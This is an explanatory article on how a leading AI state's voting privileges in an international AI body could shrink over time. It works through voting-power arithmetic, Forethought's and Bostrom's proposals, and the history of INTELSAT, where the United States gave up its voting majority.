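# Declining or time-limited voting privileges for a leading AI state

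## Voting privileges and the idea of letting them shrink

A declining voting privilege gives one member of an international organisation more control over decisions than the other members have, then reduces or removes that advantage under rules that everyone accepted at the start. Some writers on AI governance have considered such a privilege for a future body that would oversee or build advanced AI. It would go to the leading state, the one with the most capable AI. Rivals, the states competing with the leader in AI, would have to decide whether to accept the arrangement. No existing AI body has publicly adopted such terms, so most of the evidence comes from older organisations, such as the satellite consortium INTELSAT, where the United States gave up its voting majority.

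### How international bodies vote

The simplest rule gives every state one vote. In a twenty-member body that decides by simple majority, any eleven members can pass a proposal, whatever their size. Most treaties work this way, according to *Voting rights in treaties* (Schouten, Balasubramaniam and Love, 2024). But the rule gives people in different countries very unequal voting power. MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) estimate in *Thoughts on AGI and world government* that about a hundred smaller countries would each have at least a hundred times as many votes per person as the United States.

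Other bodies weight the votes, usually by money contributed or by use of a shared service. A member's voting weight is its percentage of all votes. In a body of six, for example, the leader might hold 40 of 100 votes and the other five members 12 each. The leader's power then depends on the decision threshold, the percentage of votes a proposal needs to pass. If the threshold is 51, the leader and any one partner can pass a proposal with 52 votes, but the other five can also pass one against the leader's wishes with 60. If the threshold is 70, those 60 votes are not enough, so the leader's 40 votes are a blocking share, meaning that nothing can pass without them. A member can block proposals alone when its weight is greater than 100 minus the threshold, which is 30 in this case.

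A treaty can also simply write the veto down. Suppose the same six states have one vote each and four votes carry a proposal, but the text allows the leader to stop any decision. A proposal with five votes behind it then fails if the leader objects. The word "veto" covers both cases here, the written right and the blocking share, but they age differently. A written veto lasts until the members amend the treaty or a date in the text ends it. A blocking share can disappear through arithmetic alone, without anyone touching the rule. (Voting power, meaning how often a member's vote changes the outcome, is a separate quantity again, and it can be far from the voting weight.)

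Consensus gives every member a veto. At the World Trade Organization (WTO), a decision is taken by consensus if no member present formally objects, and voting is only the fallback, according to South Centre's *WTO Reform Proposals on Decision Making* (2026). Van den Bossche, in *In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision Making*, describes how one member used this veto to keep an agreement on investment out of the WTO's rulebook, although 126 members, more than three quarters of the total, were parties to it. Unanimity rules can likewise make weighted votes irrelevant. At ITER, the international fusion project, the European Union has about 45 percent of the votes and no other member has more than about 10 percent, but many issues require unanimity, according to *Lit review of some international organisations*, an informal research note. On those issues, any member can block a decision,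 whatever its share of the votes. A leader that expects to lose votes therefore has a good reason to ask for consensus, because its veto would not depend on how many votes it has.

### How a privilege can decline, and what can drive it

A decline schedule sets when the leader's privilege shrinks and by how much. The most direct version cuts the leader's voting weight. In the six-member body with a threshold of 70, suppose the leader gives up two votes a year, which the others divide among themselves. After four years the leader has 32 votes and the others have 68, so the leader can still block a decision. In the fifth year the split is 30 to 70, and the others can pass a decision without the leader. A steady decline in votes can therefore leave the leader's veto unchanged for years and then end it all at once.

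Lowering the threshold can also remove the leader's veto without changing anyone's votes. If the leader keeps 40 votes but the threshold falls from 70 to 60, the five others can act without it. Conversely, if the leader falls to 30 votes but the threshold rises to 75, it can still block decisions. A promise to reduce the leader's votes is therefore worth little unless the text also fixes the threshold, or at least denies the leader the power to raise it.

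A body can also narrow the subjects that the veto covers. The leader might start with a veto over everything and after five years keep it only for inspections on its own territory. The choice of remaining subjects matters because a leader that keeps its veto over treaty amendments can protect its other remaining privileges.

The veto can also become a power to delay. An objection would hold up a decision for twelve months, after which the same majority could pass it again. In Britain, the Parliament Act 1911 replaced the House of Lords' veto over most bills with a power to delay them for about two years. The faster a field moves, the less a state concedes by accepting this change. A year's delay that would be a nuisance for a pension bill could defeat the purpose of a limit on training a new AI model, because the model could be trained before the limit took effect.

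Finally, the whole agreement can expire. A sunset clause ends a rule or privilege on a set date unless the members renew it. If the clause covers the entire agreement, the other members' obligations end along with the leader's privilege. The important term is then the default rule, which applies if the members fail to agree on a successor agreement. If the old terms continue by default, the leader can keep its privilege by stalling. If everything lapses, the leader loses its votes but regains its freedom of action, and it may prefer that outcome.

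Four kinds of event can drive any of these changes. The simplest is a fixed date, such as the leader losing its veto in the tenth year, whatever has happened by then. Growth in membership or use can dilute the leader's share. If the leader keeps 40 votes out of an original 100 and each new member brings 12 of its own, the leader's weight falls to 35.7 percent with one new member, 32.3 with two and 29.4 with three, at which point the others can pass a proposal that needs 70 percent. The leader still has all 40 of its votes, though if it had a veto over admissions it could keep new members out. Periodic review leaves the new weights undecided and requires the members to meet and negotiate them every few years. A capability trigger would tie the reduction to a measured fact about AI, such as a narrower gap between the leader's best model and its rivals' best, so the members would also have to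 agree on what to measure and who controls the measurement.

### The case for a shrinking privilege

The leading state can build advanced AI without the body, so it has a good outside option (what it can get by leaving or never joining) and little reason to join on equal terms. MacAskill and Hadshar expect weighted votes to make an international project more palatable to the United States, and they worry that a push for fully global democratic control would lead it to go ahead alone. Other states resist lasting control by a few. At the July 2026 launch of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed and hosts, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that AI could not be governed by "a handful of countries or a handful of companies", as reported in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Guterres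 took no position on voting rules, but a permanent veto for one state would be hard to reconcile with the principle he stated. A shrinking privilege gives the leader control in the early years and gives everyone else a date or a condition for its end. However, MacAskill and Hadshar take seriously the possibility that the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, would soon be far stronger than any government outside it. If that is right, the most important decisions could be made before the other members receive their votes.

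The United States is the leading state in late 2026, and its lead over China is narrow. In August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was third on the Vals Index, a ranking of AI models, behind two Claude models from the American company Anthropic, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). Third place doesn't show how far behind Kimi K3 was, and American companies have released stronger models since. As of December, the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the best Chinese models that anyone can download are some months behind. The leading laboratories also have stronger models that they have not released, so comparing public models may give the wrong size for the lead.

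A lead of months is short compared with the life of a treaty. If the United States' veto were set to expire after ten years, it could still hold the veto years after another state had overtaken it. It could also lose the veto while its lead was growing, a risk an American government would presumably consider carefully before signing.

### How existing AI bodies decide

The AI bodies that states have created so far offer little to copy. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly set the terms for an international scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance in resolution 79/325. The panel's forty members are experts who serve in a personal capacity, so there is no national seat to which a voting weight could attach, and the dialogue is a forum for discussion. The international network of AI safety institutes, which links government agencies that test AI models, began in 2024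 with a joint mission statement instead of a treaty, and its members cooperate on technical questions such as testing methods. None of these three bodies can order a state to do anything, so states have much less reason to bargain over votes in them.

WAICO is a closer case, since it is a treaty organisation with member states. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental body and counts 29 signatories on July 16. In *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 曹 and 孙 (2026) reported for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua that by November WAICO had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement.

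The agreement contains decision-making procedures. 孙 and 周 (2026), in *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作*, another Xinhua report, mention them without giving the voting rule, and add that members will act on the principles of sovereign equality, mutual respect and consultation. That language fits one vote per state, or consensus, better than weighted votes, but it isn't conclusive because bodies with weighted voting also profess sovereign equality. Veronika Blablová, a researcher who contributed to CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), wrote in August that little was known about how the organisation would function or who would fund it.

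Even a published voting rule from WAICO would be of limited use as a precedent, because the United States was not among the signatories and WAICO has not had to work out terms for the leading state. Its priorities are training, technical cooperation and access to AI for developing countries, and 孙 and 周 report that membership will place no unnecessary constraints on any country's AI development. Negotiating votes would be much harder for a body that could halt a training run.

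### What AI proposals provide for the leader's votes over time

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes a model with no treaty body at its centre in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). In its most fully developed version, a publicly traded American company develops AGI, and investors from all over the world, including foreign governments, buy its shares. Different classes of share could carry 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each. Bostrom offers these numbers only as an illustration, but under them a holder of 1,000 top-class shares would outvote the holders of 900,000 one-vote shares, so control could be far out of proportion to ownership. Any single foreign country might face a cap of, for example, 20 percent of the shares.

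American voting weight in such a company could fall as foreigners bought shares, though not on a set schedule. This would matter less than it seems to, because the host government's real veto comes from its jurisdiction. Without owning any shares, the government could forbid the company to release a product, or shut down work on more advanced models until they met safety standards. Bostrom would have the host give up some other powers, such as nationalising the company or forcing foreign shareholders to sell, and suggests writing these pledges into laws and treaties. The main text attaches no end date or trigger to the powers the host keeps, although Bostrom intends the whole model for an intermediate period before full superintelligence.

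One of the proposal's limits on the host is technical. Several countries would each hold a cryptographic key, and the company's data centres would run only while enough of those countries kept sending signed messages. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, any six could stop the machines by withholding their messages, but no country could do so alone. Bostrom intends this to protect the company from seizure by the United States. In effect, it also gives the other states a collective blocking share that does not depend on the host's good faith, as long as the host cannot bypass the hardware.

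The MAGIC consortium, which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in 2023, would require much more of states. It would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would enforce a moratorium on all other such work. The leading state would have to give up its own projects, and with them most of its outside option, so votes in the consortium would matter far more than votes in any existing AI body.

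Proposals from the research group Forethought come nearest to a time-limited privilege. One, modelled on INTELSAT, would give the United States 52 percent of the votes. In their note on world government, MacAskill and Hadshar favour a coalition of democracies with weighted votes. The arrangement would be explicitly interim, and members would be bound to renegotiate it after a certain number of years. The weights would stay fixed until then because, they argue, if votes followed population, a country could seize control by multiplying its citizens, including digital ones, once AGI made that possible. They concede that fixed weights could drift far out of proportion, and they hold all of these views weakly. They want a time limit because they think people will design better institutions later with AI's help, not because they think the leader's share should fall. The note therefore gives no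 figure for the American share after the renegotiation and no default rule if the talks fail.

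## How much power a given share of the votes confers

### Deciding alone and blocking alone

A leader can pass decisions alone if its voting weight reaches the decision threshold, and it can block them alone if its weight exceeds 100 percent minus the threshold. With a threshold of two thirds, it needs 66.7 percent of the votes to pass a decision alone and more than 33.3 percent to block one. A leader with a weight between those figures can veto decisions but needs partners to pass them.

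Under a simple majority (more than half of the votes), a member with 51 percent can pass or block any proposal alone. A leader whose share falls from 51 to 49 percent therefore loses both powers over ordinary business.

### Counting the votes that change an outcome

When no member can act alone, the leader's influence depends on how the remaining votes are divided. The most common measure of this influence is the Banzhaf index, which is based on swings. A member has one swing for each possible group of other members that would lose a vote without it but win with it. The member's index is its number of swings divided by the total for all members, so the indices sum to 100 percent.

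The table applies this to an invented five-member body that needs more than 50 percent of the votes to make a decision. The other four members can form 16 groups, including the empty group and the group of all four.

| Leader's votes | Other members' votes | Leader's swings | All members' swings | Leader's Banzhaf index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 12, 8, 18, 10 | 16 | 16 | 100% |
| 49 | 13, 9, 19, 10 | 14 | 22 | 64% |
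| 40 | 16, 12, 20, 12 | 14 | 22 | 64% |
| 34 | 18, 14, 21, 13 | 10 | 26 | 38% |
| 30 | 19, 15, 22, 14 | 8 | 28 | 29% |

With 52 votes the leader decides everything. With 49 it needs one partner, but any partner will do, and the others can outvote it only if all four agree. That is still true at 40 votes, since the leader and the smallest member have 52 together and no three of the others have more than 48. At 34 votes neither of the two smallest members is enough alone, so the leader needs one of the two larger members or both of the smaller ones. At 30 votes only the member with 22 can complete a majority with the leader alone, and that member has 8 swings, the same number as the leader. Because the leader's power falls in steps as its weight declines, a schedule that moved it from 49 votes to 40 over several years would look like steady progress but leave its voting power unchanged.

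However, the index is a poor guide to the value of a veto. In the six-member body with a threshold of 70, the leader starts with 40 votes and gives up two a year. Its index stays at 35 percent as its weight falls from 40 to 32, then drops to only 30 percent in the fifth year, when the veto ends. Yet a government might regard the end of its veto as the whole concession. The drop is small because the other five members can form 32 groups, and the end of the veto changes the result for only one of them, the group in which all five vote yes. Banzhaf's method treats all 32 groups as equally likely, but the other five may well vote together against the leader in most real disputes over its privileges.

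### Why a high threshold can cost the leader influence

The Board of Governors of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) uses weighted votes, with two main thresholds of 50 percent for most decisions and 85 percent for some important ones. Petróczy (2026), in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, calculated the Banzhaf index of all 191 members. The United States has 16.49 percent of the votes. Its index is 23.26 percent at the 50 percent threshold but only 2.90 percent at 85 percent, even though only the higher threshold gives it a veto. Japan has 6.14 percent of the votes and no veto, and its index is 5.54 percent at the lower threshold and also 2.90 percent at the higher one.

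If the five-member body keeps its weights of 40, 16, 12, 20 and 12 but raises the threshold to 70, for example, the leader gains a veto, because the other four members have only 60 votes. Yet the leader's index falls from 64 to 40 percent. Only 8 combinations of members can now pass a proposal, down from 16, and the leader is essential to all 8. But the member with 20 votes is now essential to 6 combinations, up from 2 under a simple majority. A high threshold makes many members hard to do without, which reduces the leader's share of all the swings.

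The index combines two kinds of power that the sociologist James Coleman measured separately. A member's power to prevent action is its number of swings divided by the number of combinations that can pass a proposal. Its power to initiate action is the same number divided by the number of combinations that can't. Under a simple majority, the leader in the example scores 14 out of 16, or 88 percent, on both. At a threshold of 70, its power to prevent action rises to 8 out of 8, or 100 percent, and its power to initiate action falls to 8 out of 24, or 33 percent.

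Leech (2002), in *Voting Power in the Governance of the International Monetary Fund*, applied Coleman's measures of the power to prevent action and the power to initiate it to the IMF's votes of 1999, when the United States had 17.55 percent. Under a simple majority, the United States scored 76 percent on both measures. At a 60 percent threshold, its power to prevent action was 98 percent and its power to initiate it was 28 percent. At 70 percent, its power to prevent action was almost 100 percent and its power to initiate it was 3 percent. At 85 percent, its power to initiate action was about one in 80,000. Leech warns against reading Banzhaf shares at different thresholds as amounts of power, because the total number of swings also changes with the threshold. For example, Petróczy's 2.90 percent is a share of a much smaller total than the 23.26 percent.

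In 1943, when the United States was proposing a four-fifths majority for the IMF's major decisions, John Maynard Keynes argued that the rule would limit American power to obtain changes as much as it increased American power to stop them, because small groups of other countries could block changes too. Leech concludes that the United States should support simple majorities for all decisions. It would lose its certain veto, but its vote would still be essential to 76 percent of the combinations of countries able to pass a proposal, compared with under 17 percent for Japan. On these figures, to have 17.55 percent of the voting power, the United States would need almost 70 percent of the votes at the 85 percent threshold but only 14 percent at a simple majority.

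Whether a leading AI state should follow this advice depends on what it wants from the body. A state that can build advanced AI by itself needs no one's permission to start, so in a body that mainly restricts AI, it mainly wants to block decisions, and a high threshold makes that easier. If the body builds AI jointly and spends the members' money, a leader that can't get decisions passed gains little from having the largest share of the votes. The leader's interest could also change as its lead shrinks, because a state that has fallen behind may want the body to restrain others.

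Rivals have reason to read the whole voting rule because voting power is sensitive to the threshold. In *Computing the Power Distribution in the IMF*, Kurz (2016) produced exact figures for all 188 members at the time and likewise found the Banzhaf shares rather sensitive to the threshold. Petróczy calculates that, with the IMF's present weights, a threshold of 58 or 59 percent would bring members' power closest to their weights. A body whose weights changed every year would have to repeat the calculation, because the threshold that matched power to weight in its first year might no longer do so in its tenth.

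### When fewer votes bring more power

Cutting the leader's votes can even increase its power. Fischer and Schotter (1978) called this the paradox of redistribution in *The inevitability of the "paradox of redistribution" in the allocation of voting weights*. In their example, three members have 55, 35 and 10 votes, and a decision needs more than 70 of the 100 votes. The two larger members need each other because neither can reach 70 with the smallest. Each therefore has half of the power, and the smallest has none. If the weights change to 50, 25 and 25, the largest member loses five votes but can now reach 75 with either of the others. Its Banzhaf index rises from 50 to 60 percent.

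Luxembourg was once in a similar position to the member with 10 votes and no power in the first version. It had votes in the Council of the European Communities from 1958 to 1972, but according to the standard calculation they could never change an outcome.

Fischer and Schotter proved that in any body with six or more members, whatever the starting weights, some redistribution takes votes from at least one member and gives it more power. Their proof looks at the weakest of six members, which can have at most a sixth of the power. However few votes a member has, it can have a fifth of the power if the other votes are divided suitably, so the weakest member could lose votes and still gain power. Under a simple majority, the result holds with as few as four members. In simulations with six members and a simple majority, this paradox appeared in about 30 percent of random redistributions.

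These results apply less directly to a leader, because the proof concerns the weakest member and the simulations replaced one random set of weights with another, which is far more drastic than a planned cut of a few points. A leader that already decides everything alone has no power left to gain. The three-member example is the relevant one, because its largest member gains power as a result of where the votes go. Taking votes from the leader and breaking up the second-largest share can leave the leader with more partners to choose from.

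Fischer and Schotter report a similar case at the IMF in the 1970s, where 38 members lost weight but gained power in a reallocation of votes. Dreyer and Schotter (1980), in *Power Relationships in the International Monetary Fund*, argued that the changes that took effect in April 1978 may in many cases have done the opposite of what their framers intended. The same reform raised the main threshold from 80 to 85 percent. Higher thresholds spread power more evenly, so the rise may account for some of the 38 cases, though Fischer and Schotter point out that the paradox can occur without one.

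### What these measures leave out

Power indices don't account for what members want. The political scientists Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis criticised them for this, arguing that they explained nothing about how the European Union actually made decisions. Leech replies that the indices are meant for designing institutions, not for predicting behaviour. He adds that formal votes at the IMF are very rare, but members bargain towards consensus knowing what would happen if someone called a vote. His reply seems right, but the figures still describe a body whose members have no habitual allies, and some members of any AI body would have them.

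An alliance among small members can leave a large member with no power. Petróczy gives the example of one member with 20 percent of the votes and 200 small members that share the rest equally. At a simple majority, the large member's Banzhaf index is 98 percent, because 200 members voting independently tend to split almost evenly, which lets the large member's votes decide the outcome. If the small members always voted together, their 80 percent would decide every vote and the large member would have no power. Without such an alliance, the large member scores only 25 percent on another measure, the Shapley–Shubik index. This is the share of cases in which a member's votes bring the total to the threshold when members join a proposal one at a time in random order. Petróczy prefers the Banzhaf index for bodies of this kind, citing evidence from Leech that the Shapley–Shubik index understates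 the largest member's influence.

The effect of a decline schedule therefore depends as much on the leader's allies as on its own voting weight. Reducing the leader's votes may not weaken it if those votes go to close allies, or if they are spread thinly over many small states that don't coordinate.

### Forethought's plan for the American share

William MacAskill proposes a full distribution of votes for an AI body in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which includes a draft treaty in plain English. He expects many of the details to be wrong and gives them so that people have something concrete to criticise. The body would hire one or more companies to build AGI. Members would need its approval to train models elsewhere using more than 10^27 FLOP (arithmetic operations).

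The nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity, and the other eight founders would hold 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent would go to countries that keep to the training limit and don't attack members. The remaining 23 percent would be offered for sale in stages to other states, companies and individuals. States would vote in proportion to their equity, while companies and individuals would have no votes. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) justifies this arrangement by arguing that an international project can bring most of its benefits if other countries have real influence over a small number of decisions and the United States makes the rest.

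Most decisions need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. These seem to include changes to the training limit, because the draft leaves those changes to the organisation and does not list them as major decisions. If so, the United States could decide by itself how large a model any other member may train without permission.

Major decisions need two thirds of the votes. In the draft, these include choosing the company, setting limits on the values and instructions built into the AI, deploying a model, releasing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), enforcing the rules and amending the treaty. If every share carries a vote, the United States is 14.7 percentage points short of passing these decisions alone. With all eight other founders it has 67 percent, a third of a point more than it needs. Non-founders could hold at most 33 percent, a third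 of a point too little to block a decision. Even if a rival such as China, which the plan invites to join as a non-founder, bought every share on sale, it could not stop a decision on which the founders agreed.

The Banzhaf index roughly measures each group's power over major decisions. If each of the four groups voted as a bloc and only states bought the shares on sale, the United States would have 60 percent of the power, the other founders 20 percent and the buyers 20 percent. The countries in good standing would have none, because their 10 points are too few to give the United States a two-thirds majority and are not needed once the other founders or the buyers have joined it. In practice the groups would sometimes split, and then those 10 points could matter.

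The United States would lose sole control over ordinary decisions well before it lost its veto over major ones. Its sole control would end when its voting weight fell from 52 to 50 percent, and just below 50 percent the others could outvote it. Its veto would last until its weight fell to 33.3 percent, a loss of nearly 19 points. Until then, it could also block any amendment that reduced its own votes, because amendments are major decisions.

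### Shares that carry no votes

These figures change if the body leaves non-voting shares out of the count, which the draft doesn't settle. If companies bought 22 of the 23 points on sale, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 78, which is exactly two thirds. If they bought more than 22, it would have more than two thirds and could make every major decision alone, including amendments. Its share would be 67.5 percent if companies bought all 23. It would also have 67.5 percent on the first day, before any of the 23 points had been sold, if unsold shares didn't count either.

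Countries in good standing, which receive equity without joining, may also have no vote, because the draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership. If their 10 points carried no vote and companies held all 23 of the other points in doubt, the United States would have 52 votes out of 67, or 78 percent.

If shares without votes still counted toward the total, a major decision would need 66.7 percent of all the equity, and the United States would always need partners. But the other founders could then block a decision with their 15 points. If companies held 23 points, only 77 would carry votes, and a proposal that the other founders opposed could get at most 62.

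A schedule that reduced the American equity would have the same problem. Suppose companies held the 23 points as silent shares and the United States transferred 12 of its 52 points to other states. The United States would then have 40 percent of the equity but 52 percent of the votes, because silent shares are not counted. That would be enough to keep its control of ordinary decisions.

In MacAskill's summary of the plan, major decisions also need the agreement of two thirds of the founding members, which means six of the nine. This is a safeguard against American control, because any four founders could stop a major decision even if the United States had more than two thirds of the votes. The draft treaty leaves this requirement out and requires only two thirds of the vote share, so the United States could make major decisions alone if it held that share. The founders' requirement also has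 a drawback, because it gives them a privilege that doesn't decline. If China or another later member became the leading AI state, it would still not count as a founder.

The draft is explicitly interim and requires definitive arrangements within five years of the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first. If necessary, an expert committee would decide whether AGI had been developed. The draft doesn't specify who appoints the committee. If appointments were an ordinary decision, the United States could choose the members alone and so influence when the five years began.

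The draft also has no default rule for what happens if the deadline passes without a new agreement. If the interim terms continued, the United States could keep its 52 percent of the votes by stalling. If they lapsed, the limits on training outside the project would end when AGI might already exist. A first renegotiation five years after AGI is also late if the first project becomes as strong as MacAskill and Hadshar fear.

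### What a schedule has to fix together

Forethought's plan has no decline schedule, but suppose that every share carried a vote and that the United States gave up four percentage points a year to states outside the founding group. After one year, it would have 48 percent and no longer control ordinary decisions. After four years, it would have 36 percent and could still block major decisions, but after five it would have 32 percent and could no longer block them.

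A floor, meaning a minimum below which the leader's weight may not fall, could prevent the leader from ever losing its veto over major decisions. A floor of 35 percent would make the veto permanent, while a floor of 33 percent would let it end. A negotiator who looked only at voting weights might concede the two-point difference as trivial.

Raising the threshold from two thirds to 75 percent would also prolong the American veto, which would then end in the seventh year, when the United States would hold 24 percent of the votes. Before the first cut, the United States and the other eight founders would have enough votes to make this change or to repeal the schedule. Either move would need all or nearly all of the founders unless other states voted with them, which gives the schedule some protection. But the states due to receive the American votes could not block either move on their own.

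Amendments therefore need their own rule. One option is to require a majority of states as well as a majority of votes. The International Development Association, the part of the World Bank that lends to the poorest countries, requires amendments to have the support of three fifths of its members, holding four fifths of the votes, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026). Under that rule, the United States and eight allies could not rewrite the schedule in a body of fifty states, whatever their voting weight. The four-fifths threshold would also let the United States veto any amendment until its own weight fell to 20 percent, which would take eight years in this example.

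The leader could not use its veto over amendments to stop the schedule if the treaty set out every cut to its voting share in advance and each took effect without a further vote. A high amendment threshold would then make the cuts hard to repeal. If each cut needed a new amendment, the leader could stop the schedule at the first cut.

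## INTELSAT, where the United States gave up its voting majority

INTELSAT, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, built and ran the first global system of communications satellites. It began in 1964 under interim terms that gave the United States 61 percent of the votes and committed the members to negotiate permanent terms. The permanent terms took effect in 1973 and capped each member's share of the votes at 40 percent. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recommends considering INTELSAT as a model for an international project to build AGI, partly because its terms gave the United States early control in exchange for less influence later.

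A private company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), represented the United States. Congress provided for it in a 1962 act. Telecommunications carriers and the general public each held half of its shares, and the president appointed three of its fifteen directors. COMSAT cast the American votes and also managed the satellites for all the members. The United States therefore had two privileges to lose, its voting majority and COMSAT's position as manager.

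### The majority of 1964

Each member's votes equalled its quota, the percentage of the building costs it had to pay. The annex to the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) gives the United States a quota of 61.0, Britain 8.4, and France and West Germany 6.1 each. Fifteen other states shared the remaining 18.4.

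The negotiators had based these quotas mainly on forecasts of the long-distance telephone traffic that satellites could carry in 1968. The forecasts included domestic calls over more than two thousand kilometres, which raised the American figure because of places such as Hawaii and Puerto Rico. The quotas did not change with actual use afterwards. In *Definitive Arrangements for INTELSAT* (1967), a paper for the later talks, the US delegation predicted that quotas and use would differ substantially by 1969.

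Each new member received a quota, and everyone else's shrank in proportion. But the newcomers' original quotas could total no more than 17 percent, so the founders kept at least 83 percent of their opening shares. New members could therefore reduce the American share from 61 percent to no less than 50.6 percent, which was still a majority. A limit of 19 percent would have let it fall to 49.4 percent. The American quota could fall further only if the United States declined to pay its part of any costs above the original estimate of $200 million.

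Forethought's report gives the opening American share as 60.1 percent and the floor as 50.5 percent. These figures are inconsistent, because 83 percent of 60.1 is 49.9, which is less than half. The annex's figure of 61.0 percent does guarantee a majority.

### Who had to agree with whom

A committee of members' representatives ran INTELSAT, and small members had to form groups with at least 1.5 percent of the votes to get a seat. The committee had to seek unanimity first. If that failed, a simple majority of the votes cast decided ordinary matters, so the United States could win alone. Other members still had to attend, because a meeting required at least 8.5 votes besides the American ones.

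Fourteen kinds of decision had a higher threshold. They included the type of satellite, budgets, large contracts, launches, user charges and COMSAT's fee. The votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's votes by at least 12.5, which at the start meant 73.5 votes. The other members together had 39, so none of these decisions could pass without the United States, which needed 12.5 votes from the other members.

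Australia, Canada and Japan had a combined 8.5 votes. According to Forethought, the United States had insisted on including them in the negotiations as a counterweight to the Europeans, who bargained as a bloc. Even with the support of all three, the United States needed four more votes from Europe. Britain, France or West Germany could each supply them alone, and so could Italy and Switzerland together. The Europeans could therefore block a major decision only if all of their largest members voted together.

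For some decisions, the margin fell from 12.5 to 8.5 after sixty days without agreement. With the votes of Australia, Canada and Japan, the United States could then just reach the margin, so the Europeans could delay a decision but not block it. The lower margin applied to the type of satellite for the first global network, and to the budgets, contracts and launches needed to build it. It did not apply to user charges, COMSAT's fee or the quotas of new members. The United States could therefore most easily secure decisions on the early technical choices, which it cared about most.

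New members altered this arithmetic because the margins were fixed numbers of votes while the founders' quotas shrank. As soon as the first newcomer joined, the combined votes of Australia, Canada and Japan fell below 8.5. But most newcomers came from outside Europe. Once these non-European newcomers had about 4.4 percent of the votes, the United States could reach the 12.5-vote margin with them, Australia, Canada and Japan, without any European support. Growth in membership therefore reduced the American share but could also end Europe's ability to block decisions.

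The American veto was never at risk under these rules. To pass a major decision without the United States, the other members needed 12.5 more votes than it had. That was possible only if the American share fell to 43.75 percent or less, and the floor on that share was almost seven points higher.

COMSAT's role as manager gave the United States further control. COMSAT drafted the annual budgets, recommended the type of satellite and selected contractors, although the committee had to approve contracts above $500,000. It had ordered the first satellite before the agreement existed, and the other members agreed to honour its earlier contracts. The treaty named COMSAT as manager, so the committee could not vote to replace it.

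### The promise to renegotiate

The interim agreement set no date for reducing the American quota. It required the committee to report on permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969 and the United States to convene a conference within three months of the report. The members also agreed to seek new terms to take effect by 1 January 1970. Those terms had to protect existing investments, be open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union, and give all parties a chance to contribute to general policy. They did not have to give the United States fewer votes, and the committee had to consider whether to make the interim arrangements permanent.

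The interim agreement stayed in force until new terms replaced it, so delay preserved the American majority and COMSAT's position. Forethought reports that the American negotiators of 1964 tried to make the interim period last as long as possible.

The committee delivered its report in December 1968, and the first conference opened in February 1969. Leonard Marks, who led the American delegation, thought one conference would be enough. Abbott Washburn, who took over the delegation at the end of 1969 and also chaired the negotiations, recalled that they took 27 months (Seavey, *Interview with Abbott Washburn*, 1985).

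The United States had set out its position in October 1967 and kept to most of it in February 1969. Votes would depend on actual use of the satellites, with no member holding more than 50 percent, and substantive decisions would need two thirds of the votes. COMSAT would remain manager unless members with two thirds of the investment supported replacing it, so the United States could have protected COMSAT until its own share fell to a third. The American draft of 1969 also barred members from using any other satellite system for international public traffic.

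Many other members wanted an international staff to run the system, and the Europeans wanted the right to build regional satellites. In 1970 Japan and Australia proposed a package of compromises, which a working group turned into a draft. A final conference began in April 1971 and agreed on the text in May. Governments could sign it from 20 August, and it took effect on 12 February 1973. By then the interim terms had lasted eight and a half years, over three years beyond the target.

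The members had agreed on the text 21 months before that period ended. The text could take effect only once two thirds of the interim members had joined, including states that held two thirds of the quotas. The United States still held more than half of the quotas, so the old terms could not end without its consent. It had originally proposed requiring 80 percent of the quotas, which would also have given the European founders a collective veto.

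### The terms of 1971

The permanent treaty, which the United Nations published as *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), made each member's investment share equal to its percentage of all use of the satellites. The accompanying operating agreement of 1971 measured use by the charges each member owed over six months, and reset the shares every 1 March. Votes on the new Board of Governors were based only on international traffic and on domestic traffic across seas or similar barriers, so a large country could not gain votes by sending ordinary domestic calls through the satellites.

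No governor could cast more than 40 percent of the votes, and the other governors divided any excess equally. If the United States accounted for 52 percent of the use and the board had 23 other governors, each of them would receive about half a point from the 12 points above the cap. That would increase the votes of a governor with 1 percent by about half, but those of a governor with 10 percent by only about a twentieth. The cap applied only to votes, so a member above 40 percent still had to finance its full share unless other members agreed to take over part of it.

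When the board could not reach unanimity, a substantive decision needed the support of either at least four governors with two thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors regardless of their share of the votes. With 40 percent of the votes, the United States could prevent the others from reaching two thirds. It could block a decision under the second rule only if at least three other governors also withheld their support. On a board of 24, any 21 of the other governors could pass a decision that the United States opposed.

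This headcount rule did more to end the American veto than the cap did. The United States had proposed a cap of 50 percent and accepted one of 40 percent. Both were above a third, so either would have let it block decisions if these had depended on voting shares alone. The lower cap mattered more when the United States wanted to pass something, because it then needed 26.7 percentage points of the vote from other governors instead of 16.7.

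| Terms | American share of votes | What a major decision needed | Could the United States block it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim agreement, at the start | 61% | American votes plus 12.5 points, or 8.5 after sixty days on some matters | Yes |
| Interim agreement, with newcomers at their limit | at least 50.6% | the same | Yes |
| American proposal of 1967 | at most 50% | two thirds of the votes | Yes, with more than a third |
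| Permanent agreement | at most 40% | two thirds of the votes and four governors, or all but three governors | No |

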